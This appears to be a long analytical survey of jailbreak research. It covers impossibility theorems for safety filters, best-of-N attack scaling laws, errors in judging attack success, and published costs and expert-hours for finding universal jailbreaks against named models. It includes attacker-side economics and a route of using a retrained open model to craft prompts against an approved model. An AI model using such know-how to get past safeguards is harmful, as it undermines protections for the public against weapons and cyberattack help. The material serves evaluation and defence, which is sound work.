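Critics object that the theorem largely restates its assumption. Anyone can split a model's probabilities into two parts and call one of them bad, so the mixture by itself assumes almost nothing. But the theorem also requires the bad part to stay bad on average after every possible prompt, and the two parts to stay distinguishable however long the text becomes. Under those conditions, it is hardly surprising that prompting the model with a long sample of the bad part's output makes it behave like the bad part.

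A non-zero probability of harmful behaviour is not enough without these conditions. For example, a model might produce a harmful sentence once in a million sentences, at random, whatever came before. No prompt would make a harmful sentence more likely. One could define the "bad writer" as the model on those occasions when its first sentence is harmful, but its second sentence would almost always be harmless. This writer doesn't stay bad, so the theorem doesn't apply.

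In real language models, by contrast, the text so far strongly affects what they write next. The mixture is a reasonable simplification of this, and the formula also shows how slowly the required prompt grows as α shrinks, which the assumption doesn't state. But the experiment supports the simplification only for the behaviours tested. Expressing a disagreeable opinion takes no skill, so the result may not carry over to working malicious code, which a model may begin and then abandon. The experiment also used a stand-in for the bad writer, because nobody knows how to extract such a component from a real model.

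Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem does not guarantee a bad sentence. Sentences are scored from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and the theorem guarantees only that the model's average score falls nearly to γ, a level the bad writer's average score never exceeds. If every sentence scores either −1 or +1 and γ is −0.1, the guaranteed share of bad sentences is only about 55%. The theorem applies to the next sentence, not a whole program, and to a model with fixed weights and no separate filter. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could work as a safeguard in theory, but by their estimates the limit would have to be only a few sentences.

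They also leave open whether refusal training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt. Their tests suggest it may, since β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before such training.

Dutt and colleagues looked for a minimum rate of harm in current models by adding filters to them and giving the filters more and more attempts to pick a safe answer. The rate of harmful answers fell at first but levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. This is weak evidence of a permanent minimum, because they used a list of keywords to identify harmful answers. This method can count a refusal as harmful because it mentions a dangerous subject, and can miss a harmful answer written in ordinary words.

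### The argument from Gödel

In May 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof of a much broader claim in the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy. Vassilev (2026) concludes in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no set of safeguards can withstand every prompt, whatever the AI system's design. In its June announcement, NIST concluded that, for any AI system, some prompt will get past the rules if an attacker can find it.

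The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, provided a program can list its proofs. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns a string's complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million random digits usually have high complexity because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that contains all the digits.

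Chaitin argued by contradiction. Suppose a proof system that proves only true statements could prove, for some string, that every program that prints it is longer than a million bits. Someone could then write a program that searches through all possible proofs, stops at the first proof of this kind, and prints the string. If the search instructions take 10,000 bits and the number one million takes another 20, this 10,020-bit program would print a string that was proved to need more than a million bits. The system therefore has no such proof. Yet the statement is true of nearly all long strings, because there are too few short programs to print them all.

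Vassilev applies this to prompts. A policy marks some prompts as unacceptable and blocks them. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, since anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it, so it must contain prompts of unlimited complexity. By Chaitin's argument, for every procedure that verifies proofs about these prompts, there is a true statement about one of them that the procedure can never verify. From this Vassilev concludes that every policy will miss some harmful prompts.

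### Where the argument breaks

The last step doesn't follow. The checker can't verify the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits", but a filter can decide whether to block the prompt without verifying that statement. The prompt in the proof comes from Γ, the set of prompts that the policy already blocks.

Suppose a policy blocks every prompt that contains the word "explosive". A filter can enforce this policy perfectly by searching for the word. One of the blocked prompts is "explosive" followed by a million random letters. By Chaitin's theorem, the filter can't prove how complex that prompt is, but it still blocks it. The policy is poor because people can ask for dangerous things without using the word, but that weakness comes from the choice of rule, not from Gödel's theorem.

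A filter that blocks everything makes the problem even clearer. Γ then contains every possible prompt, so it is infinite and the proof still applies. There are still true statements about complexity that no checker can verify, yet no prompt gets through. Since the argument applies equally well to this filter, it can't show that every set of safeguards can be defeated by some prompt. A sound proof would have to use the assumption that the system answers at least some useful requests.

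Vassilev also argues informally that language is endlessly ambiguous and safeguards are finite, so attackers will never run out of ways to hide what they want. This argument is plausible and fits the long record of jailbreaks, but it is not a proof, because finite rules can cover infinitely many prompts, as the rule about "explosive" does. NIST's conclusion may well be true of every useful system in use today, even though the theorem doesn't prove it.

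Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, develops Vassilev's approach and states the mathematics more cleanly. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, no fixed proof system can establish the combined statement "this case complies with the policy and its complexity exceeds n". The proof is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed system can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. Here too, the obstacle is proving the claim about complexity, not proving compliance. If a policy requires answers under 1,000 words, a checker can certify any compliant answer by counting its words, however complex the answer is. Even if the conclusion held, the uncertified cases would be safe ones, so a checker that rejected whatever it couldn't certify would turn away some good requests but admit no bad ones.

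No published rebuttal of Vassilev's proof seems to have appeared.

### What changes when prompts have a maximum length

Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so Vassilev gives a second proof for a finite set of prompts. In the preprint, this proof splits into two cases. In one, short programs can print every blocked prompt, so the statement about complexity is false for all these prompts. Vassilev counts this case as support for the theorem because the checker never verifies the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify, and a good checker shouldn't verify a false one.

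In the other case, the proof lets n grow until the search program is much shorter than n, but n can't grow freely in a finite set. A prompt of a million tokens has about four million characters, or 32 million bits, and a program can print any prompt by containing it. The statement is therefore false for every prompt once n is well above 32 million. The argument might be repaired for values of n between the length of the search program and this limit. But the result would still be about complexity, and the prompt would still be one that the policy blocks.

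Logic alone can't rule out a perfect filter for a finite set of prompts. If each prompt is either acceptable or not, there is a complete list of the unacceptable ones, and a filter that looked up each prompt in that list would never be wrong. The list would be far too long for anyone to write, but because it exists in principle, a proof that good filters are impossible has to include limits on computing time or on the filter's size.

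Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, addresses the related task of certifying that a model behaves properly on all inputs. For feedforward neural networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of layers, the task is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. For systems that can run any program with unlimited memory, it is undecidable, so no procedure can give the right answer in every case. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, stresses that such results concern the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

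### Filters that have less time than the model

Ball and colleagues do include limits on computing time in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts before the model does. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, cryptographic puzzles that take a set amount of computing time to solve, even for someone with many computers. They also assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, which is realistic because providers want filters to be cheap to run. The filter's developers can send the model prompts and see its answers while training the filter, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights when it is in use.

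Their last requirement is that there is a large and varied supply of innocent prompts and that the filter lets nearly all of them through. This rules out a filter that blocks everything.

Under these conditions, for any such supply of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no fast filter can tell apart from the innocent ones. The model obeys the harmful prompts, and an attacker can produce them about as quickly as an ordinary user produces innocent ones. A fast filter therefore has to block both kinds at practically the same rate, so one that stopped 99% of the harmful prompts would also stop about 99% of the innocent ones.

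This result is much stronger than Vassilev's because it covers all three of a defender's questions: the harmful prompts exist, they are easy to produce, and blocking them would ruin the service. But the theorem proves this only for at least one model, not for every model, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They reply that weaknesses which first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than 60 million dollars from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that had seemed theoretical. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that the predicted weakness also appears in unmodified commercial systems. This finding shows that particular filters failed, which the theorem alone could not show.

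The theorem doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues doubt that such a filter would be useful, because its owner could use it instead of the untrusted model and would also have to make sure the filter was safe. They raise this objection to a proposal by Bengio and colleagues to have a trustworthy "Scientist AI" supervise more dangerous systems. Bengio and colleagues accept that the supervisor must be as capable as the system it supervises. A provider might still accept double the computing costs for the most dangerous subjects. Judging requests is also a narrower task than answering them, so the filter might be easier to test.

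Ball and colleagues extend the result to stronger filters by assuming that the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. An ordinary model does not cooperate in this way, but someone who tampered with its training might make it do so.

### Filters that read the answer

A filter behind the model has an advantage because it can check the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that such filters also have a limit, even if they run longer than the model. For every model, there is another model whose answers are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates this theorem in a general framework for AI security, points out that the standard of harm depends only on the answer, while the filter receives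 both the prompt and the answer.

The theorem depends on harm being difficult to recognise, because a quick test that identified every harmful answer could serve as the filter. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the firm away from certain kinds of customer. A back door in a contributor's code could be just as hard to see, but a program that openly collects passwords and sends them to a stranger is easier to catch. So the theorem gives the company most reason to worry about harm its reviewers would also struggle to find.

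From these results, Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that judgment has to be part of the model itself. The theorems show that no method of building fast external filters can work for every model. They don't show that filters fail on any particular model, that refusal training must fail, or that a filter that reads the model's internal activations would have the same weakness.

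### Prompts that exist but are hard to find

The existence of a dangerous input is often harmless, because the input may be too hard to find. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but that doesn't mean the encryption is broken. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so an attacker making a trillion guesses a second would need about five billion billion years on average to find it. Cryptography can also protect defenders of machine learning systems, as well as attackers. Theorists have described learning tasks in which inputs that fool a classifier certainly exist, but finding one would require breaking a standard cryptographic assumption.

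Jailbreaks differ from keys in two ways that help the attacker. A wrong key reveals nothing about the right one, but a partial answer or a hesitant refusal can suggest how to change the prompt. There is also usually only one key, whereas many variants of a working prompt will work. If a search method finds a working prompt once in every f tries, and each try costs c, the average cost is f × c. At one success in a million tries and one cent a try, that is 10,000 dollars, which is too much for a prankster but affordable for a criminal group. Defenders need the actual figure for a given model, which they can get only by measuring it.

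If the assumptions of Wolf and colleagues' theorem hold and the bad writer's sentences don't vary too wildly, most long enough samples of its work succeed as prompts, so an attacker who can imitate the bad writer needs little luck to find one. Their experiment used a retrained copy of the model as the imitator. A contributor could do something similar at home with an open model. The retrained copy's output would fail the company's check because its weights have a different fingerprint, but the copy could help write a prompt for the approved model.

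Spelda and Stritecky make a more hopeful argument in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*. They show that when people can influence a model only through examples in the prompt, it can be provably impossible to estimate how many mistakes the model will make on restricted requests. A defender then can't predict these mistakes, but an attacker may not be able to cause them reliably either. This is less reassuring for the company, because its contributor can discard failed attempts and needs only one success.

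NIST's announcement acknowledges that Vassilev's proof provides no method for finding a working prompt. It describes the practical goal as making new attacks require more resources than attackers have, which would make little sense if all that mattered was whether a working prompt exists.

### What it costs to block the prompt

A defender who knows about a working prompt can always block that exact text, but it is harder to block its variants without also blocking ordinary requests that resemble them. A thief and someone cleaning an infected computer might use identical words to ask how a piece of malicious code works. Großmann cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian on attacks that manipulate an AI agent's context. Filters meant to detect these attacks did little better than chance, and the two researchers argue that fixed policies must either let some attacks through or refuse legitimate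 requests.

When harmful requests are rare, catching a few more of them can mean blocking many more useful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others stops 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 useful ones. A stricter setting that catches 99% but wrongly blocks 10% stops nine more harmful requests and about 90,000 more useful ones, or roughly 10,000 useful requests for each extra harmful one. A provider might accept that trade-off to prevent help with a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent a rude poem.

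## How do repeated attempts change the attacker's odds?

A jailbreak that works only occasionally may be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying. How many tries it takes depends on the per-attempt probability p, the chance that one attempt at one harmful request succeeds. Suppose p stays the same and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability

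1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 400. As a rule of thumb, 3/p attempts give a 95% chance, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That means 300 attempts if p is 1%, and 30,000 if p is 1 in 10,000.

The formula describes the company's contributor well, since they can rerun a prompt at home with a new seed each time.

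### What a clean test record rules out

A defender can use the same formula to estimate the highest plausible failure rate when tests find no failures. If a prompt's failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper limit at 95% confidence. For the company's own prompt, 3,000 clean runs therefore gave an upper limit of about 1 defect in 1,000 runs.

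If the true success rate is 1 in 1,000, the highest rate that the tests did not rule out, an attacker who also makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A defender who wants real assurance has to run far more tests than the attacker will make attempts. To be 95% confident that 1,000 attempts have no more than a 1% chance of success, the defender needs to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 tests without a successful jailbreak. The result also applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

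A defender who has the model's weights can measure rare failures with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then corrects for the change. Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the unsafe version gives it once in five. Each harmful answer from the unsafe version then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The method can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 runs of the real model would show no failure 95% of the time. But it measures one prompt at a time, so the defender still has to know which prompt to measure.

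### When some requests are harder than others

An attack success rate is an average over many requests, and the formula doesn't work for averages. Suppose p is 10% for half the requests in a test and 0.01% for the other half. The average p is about 5%, which the formula turns into a 99% success rate after 100 attempts at each request. But the attacker actually succeeds on nearly all the easy requests and about 1% of the hard ones, or roughly 50% overall.

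| Attempts per request | Easy half | Hard half | All requests | Formula with the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

For a given average p, differences in difficulty between requests always lower the success rate over repeated attempts. This does little to protect the company, because attackers choose their requests. Someone who doesn't care what kind of damage they cause can use all their attempts on the easy half of the requests.

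In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B, an open model, making 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. One defence stopped 99.8% of attempts and the other 95.6%. If all the requests had been equally hard, the attacks would have succeeded at least once on about 18 requests against the first defence and 99 against the second. They actually succeeded on 12 requests against the first and 10 against the second. The second defence let through about 20 times as many attempts, but those successes were concentrated on a few requests.

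The spread of success rates across requests can also change while the average stays the same. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 sampling settings, with 49 answers per request under each. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but they also raised the probability for some requests from practically zero to a small value, which was enough for one of 49 attempts to succeed.

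### The dispute over how success grows

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, up to 10,000 times, with small random changes each time. They succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models that are now several generations old. When they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each request once, unchanged, they succeeded on 0.6%. Researchers want a curve that predicts the results of such large attacks from small tests.

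The rates rose much more slowly than the simple formula predicts. Claude's was already 41% after 100 attempts. If every request had been equally hard, it would have been practically 100% after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted better:

−ln(S) = a × n^(−b)

Here S is the success rate after n attempts, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. Claude's two figures imply that b is about 0.28 and that its success rate would reach 88% after 100,000 attempts. To test the method, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the rate after 10,000. The average error for text prompts was 4.4 percentage points, and the predictions tended to be too low for the models with the highest success rates.

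Success also depended partly on luck. When the researchers reran a prompt that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time. That still greatly improves an attacker's odds, since 14 more attempts at 20% each give a 96% chance of at least one more success.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains where the power law comes from. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as in the simple formula. But after n attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those whose chance of success per attempt, p, is below about 1/n. If the share of requests with p below 1/n halves each time 1/n falls tenfold, then every tenfold increase in attempts halves the number of requests that have not yet succeeded. This relationship is a power law, and it depends on having enough very hard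 requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method. They assume that p varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameter α, which they estimate from the test, controls how fast the failures disappear:

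share failing after N attempts = share failing after n attempts × (n/N)^α

If all attempts fail for 40% of requests after 100 tries each and α is 0.4, all attempts will still have failed for about 16% after 1,000. The researchers tried three kinds of attack on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, again with 159 requests, and used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which estimates p separately for each request and applies the basic formula, was off by 12.04 points. It is less accurate because a request with a p of 1 in 1,000 usually has no successes in 100 attempts, so the method sets its p to zero and predicts that it will never succeed.

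In June 2026 Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argued that there are two regimes of growth. With no attack or a weak one, the share of requests that hold out falls as a power law. With a strong attack, it falls much faster:

share still failing ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

Here k is the number of attempts, and C, ν and μ are fitted numbers. The value of μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law continues. If the attack gives even the safest request a fixed chance of success, μ is above zero and the exponential part eventually dominates. For example, if ν is 0.3, increasing the attempts from 100 to 1,000 halves the failures when μ is zero, but divides them by about 16,000 when μ is 0.01.

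In the experiments, the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from the power law under attack. A stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it. If that pattern is general, better safety training both lowers the attacker's success rate and keeps the attacker in the slow regime.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the crossover. The September 2026 study tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion weights on up to 400 requests from AdvBench, another standard set. On two of the models, Biroli checked whether fits to at most 100 varied prompts per request predicted the results of 10,000.

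Biroli found that the exponent b rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000, without settling at any value. At the start, a tenfold increase in attempts would remove only a fifth of the remaining failures, but later it would remove 99% of them. This rise would be expected if the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across requests, because extremely hard requests are then too rare to sustain a power law. At large numbers of attempts, predictions based on this assumption were within a factor of about 1.2 of the actual share of requests that still failed. The beta method was typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one AI model and 1.9 on the other.

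Biroli explains the crossover by noting that any finite test set has a hardest request. Once the attacker has succeeded on nearly all the others, the failure rate depends only on that request and falls exponentially with more attempts. The same happens in the table of easy and hard requests, where the failure rate drops from 18% at 10,000 attempts to about 0.002% at 100,000 because no request has a success chance below 0.01% per attempt. When Biroli repeated the calculation with random subsets of the requests, the exponential stage began later in larger subsets, which suggests that it comes from the size of the test, not the model.

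| Account | What ten times as many attempts does to the remaining failures |
|---|---|
| Equal difficulty | Raises the failing share to the tenth power, for example from 50% to 0.1% |
| Power law (Hughes and colleagues, Feng and colleagues) | Divides it by about the same factor every time |
| Two regimes (Halder and colleagues) | The same factor every time under weak attack, but almost none left once a strong attack reaches the exponential stage |
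| Drifting exponent (Biroli) | Divides it by a factor that keeps growing slowly |

Biroli's explanation doesn't completely rule out a real crossover. A strong attack raises p for the hardest request too, so both accounts predict that the exponential stage will start sooner. They differ on whether that stage would disappear with a much larger set of requests, and testing this would take more than a few hundred. Biroli's model also covers only independent random variations, whereas Halder and colleagues used attacks that optimise the prompt.

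The dispute matters little when predicting results for ten times as many attempts as were tested, since even the beta method was accurate to within two percentage points on average. A developer predicting the results of a million attempts should be much more cautious, because the curves diverge and nobody has checked them at that scale.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A developer may test a thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small set of prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful answer. A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer still has some probability of producing one, so they measure this probability for each test prompt, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend to the larger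 set.

For a random set of prompts, the method assumes that −ln(p) for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the set becomes ten times larger. Suppose the worst 1 in 100 prompts in a test have a p of at least 0.01%, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have a p of at least 0.1%. Then −ln(p) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have a p of about 2%, far higher than any prompt in the test.

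Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across these settings, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten.

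Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a program can calculate directly. This understates the risk because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

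Many attempts can be dangerous even when no single prompt is likely to succeed. If each of 100,000 prompts independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. An attacker who learns from failures breaks this assumption by trying variations of prompts that nearly worked, which probably have a much higher chance of succeeding than additional random prompts. Jones and colleagues limit their claims to attackers who don't adapt, and they didn't study changes in the mix of prompts.

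*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that, even without an attacker, the forecasting method can badly underestimate the risk when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked. In an experiment with real user prompts labeled toxic, the method underestimated, for all eleven models tested, how likely a reply was to begin with an offensive word. The paper's remedy is to train models so that their rare failures follow a more predictable pattern. In two small demonstrations, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. Developers who control the training can use this remedy, but a company that receives a finished model cannot.

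### Mistakes in counting successes

All these curves depend on counting attempts correctly. The formula treats attempts as independent, but some experiments effectively repeat a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues found this error in their own work. They had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so the answers differed only because of small rounding effects on the server. They then raised the temperature and reran everything.

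They recommend checking what share of the answers to each request are different from one another. In their corrected experiments, the typical share was 97% to 100%. A low share doesn't always mean a mistake, since a filter that blocks a prompt may send the same standard refusal every time. But when the share is low, 100 attempts provide much less evidence than 100 independent ones.

Repeated attempts also give the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful, more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 harmless answers is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. An attack that never works would therefore appear to succeed on about two in five requests if each were tried 50 times.

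Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, unchanged, 100 times each. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases reported success on 100% of the requests, a trained classifier reported 80%, and a language model following written criteria reported 50%. An informal check by hand put the rate at about 42%. Some of the answers without a refusal were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Even the lowest estimate is far above the rate on the first attempt, which was zero according to all three automated judges.

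False positives from an automatic judge can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Hughes and colleagues stopped retrying a request once their judge flagged an answer as a success, then reviewed the flagged answers by hand. If they rejected an answer, they counted the request as a failure, although more attempts might have succeeded. This made some of their curves level off too early.

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal which way its errors push the result. If α is now the true success rate, the measured rate is

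(share of real successes it detects) × α + (false alarm rate) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. On the first model, the judge detects 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures as successes. On the second, it detects 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, and the second model looks more dangerous only because the judge's error rates differ between the models.

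When unsafe answers are rare, most of the successes a judge reports may be false alarms. On the same answers, Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and a stricter one flagged 0.3%. In a blind review, a person agreed with only 14% of the main judge's flags and 79% of the stricter judge's. The main judge's curves therefore mostly describe answers that a person would not call harmful. The exponent also drifted with the stricter judge, so the argument against a fixed power law still holds, but the absolute rates are unreliable.

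Some requests in test sets aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set where one "harmful" request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break the developer's rules for only one of ten requests about political activities. A model that answers the other requests gets a worse score without being less safe.

Comparisons between attacks often give one attack more attempts than the other. In one published comparison on a Llama 2 model, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack counted as successful if the best of 392 answers was harmful, while the older one had a single answer. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to another Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. At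 least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

The number of attempts can determine which attack is more successful. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another with a single attempt but better with 15 or more. A defender therefore can't tell which attack to worry about from single-attempt results.

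Most attacks also have settings, such as how many examples the prompt contains, and researchers often report results for only the best setting. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one attack under 36 settings on 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Average over settings | Best setting | Requests beaten by at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
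| Mistral-7B | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 17% | 43% |

The best figure is much higher than the attack's success rate with a typical setting, but lower than what a patient attacker can achieve. Different settings work on different requests, so a defender who blocks only the best setting leaves many requests open to attack. Some of the increase in the last column may come from having 36 attempts at each request. To separate the effect of more attempts from the effect of varying the settings, researchers would also have to run the best setting 36 times on each request.

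## How hard is it to find a working prompt in current models?

Testers measure how hard a model is to jailbreak by the money spent, the hours of expert work, the number of attempts or the success rate. The same model can look easy to jailbreak by one measure and almost impossible by another.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

In July 2026 researchers at FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what it would cost to jailbreak each one (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code collections and online forums, and combined them automatically. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 that seemed likely to work. The 360 test requests asked for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons, with 72 requests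 in each of the five domains.

A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for a model if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than four. The rest had to succeed on at least half of another 24 requests before the full test. This screening probably missed few universal jailbreaks, since one that works on exactly three-quarters of requests would fail the eight-request stage only about 3% of the time.

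| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Experience helped a great deal. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, finding a jailbreak for Grok in the cyber domain alone would cost $24. All these costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

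The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. Since no universal jailbreak was found, an attacker using this method would probably have to spend at least that much, and might spend any amount without finding one. But by the 3/n rule, finding none among 1,000 random combinations only sets an upper limit of about 0.3% on the share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so up to about 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

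FAR.AI warns in its announcement that the result for the two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety", because it covers only the attacks the researchers ran. They ran no attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. It is meant as a minimum standard, so failing it is more informative than passing. Grok and Gemini failed to stop kinds of attack that other developers already block.

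An automatic judge decided which answers counted as successes, and people labelled 600 answers to check it. The judge counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes, so the counts in the table are probably too low. If it missed successes at that rate for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured 75%. In biology, where the judge missed 33%, even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67%. The miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, because ten jailbreaks still counted as universal in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Even so, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence that none exist than finding none in the cyber domain, where the judge missed 11%.

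Mistakes by the judge probably don't explain the zeros for the strongest models. People read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real successes after rechecking the disputed cases. But neither the judge nor these readers checked whether the dangerous instructions were correct, so the study measures how often models comply, not how much their answers would help.

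### Hours of expert work

Unlike FAR.AI, which chose its attacks in advance, experts at AISI keep changing theirs until something works, and record how long that takes. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

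The time required varied widely. The table combines the report's figures with figures from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies, who works on these tests (Davies, 2025).

| What differs | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two kinds of request to one model: other harmful subjects, and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
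| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

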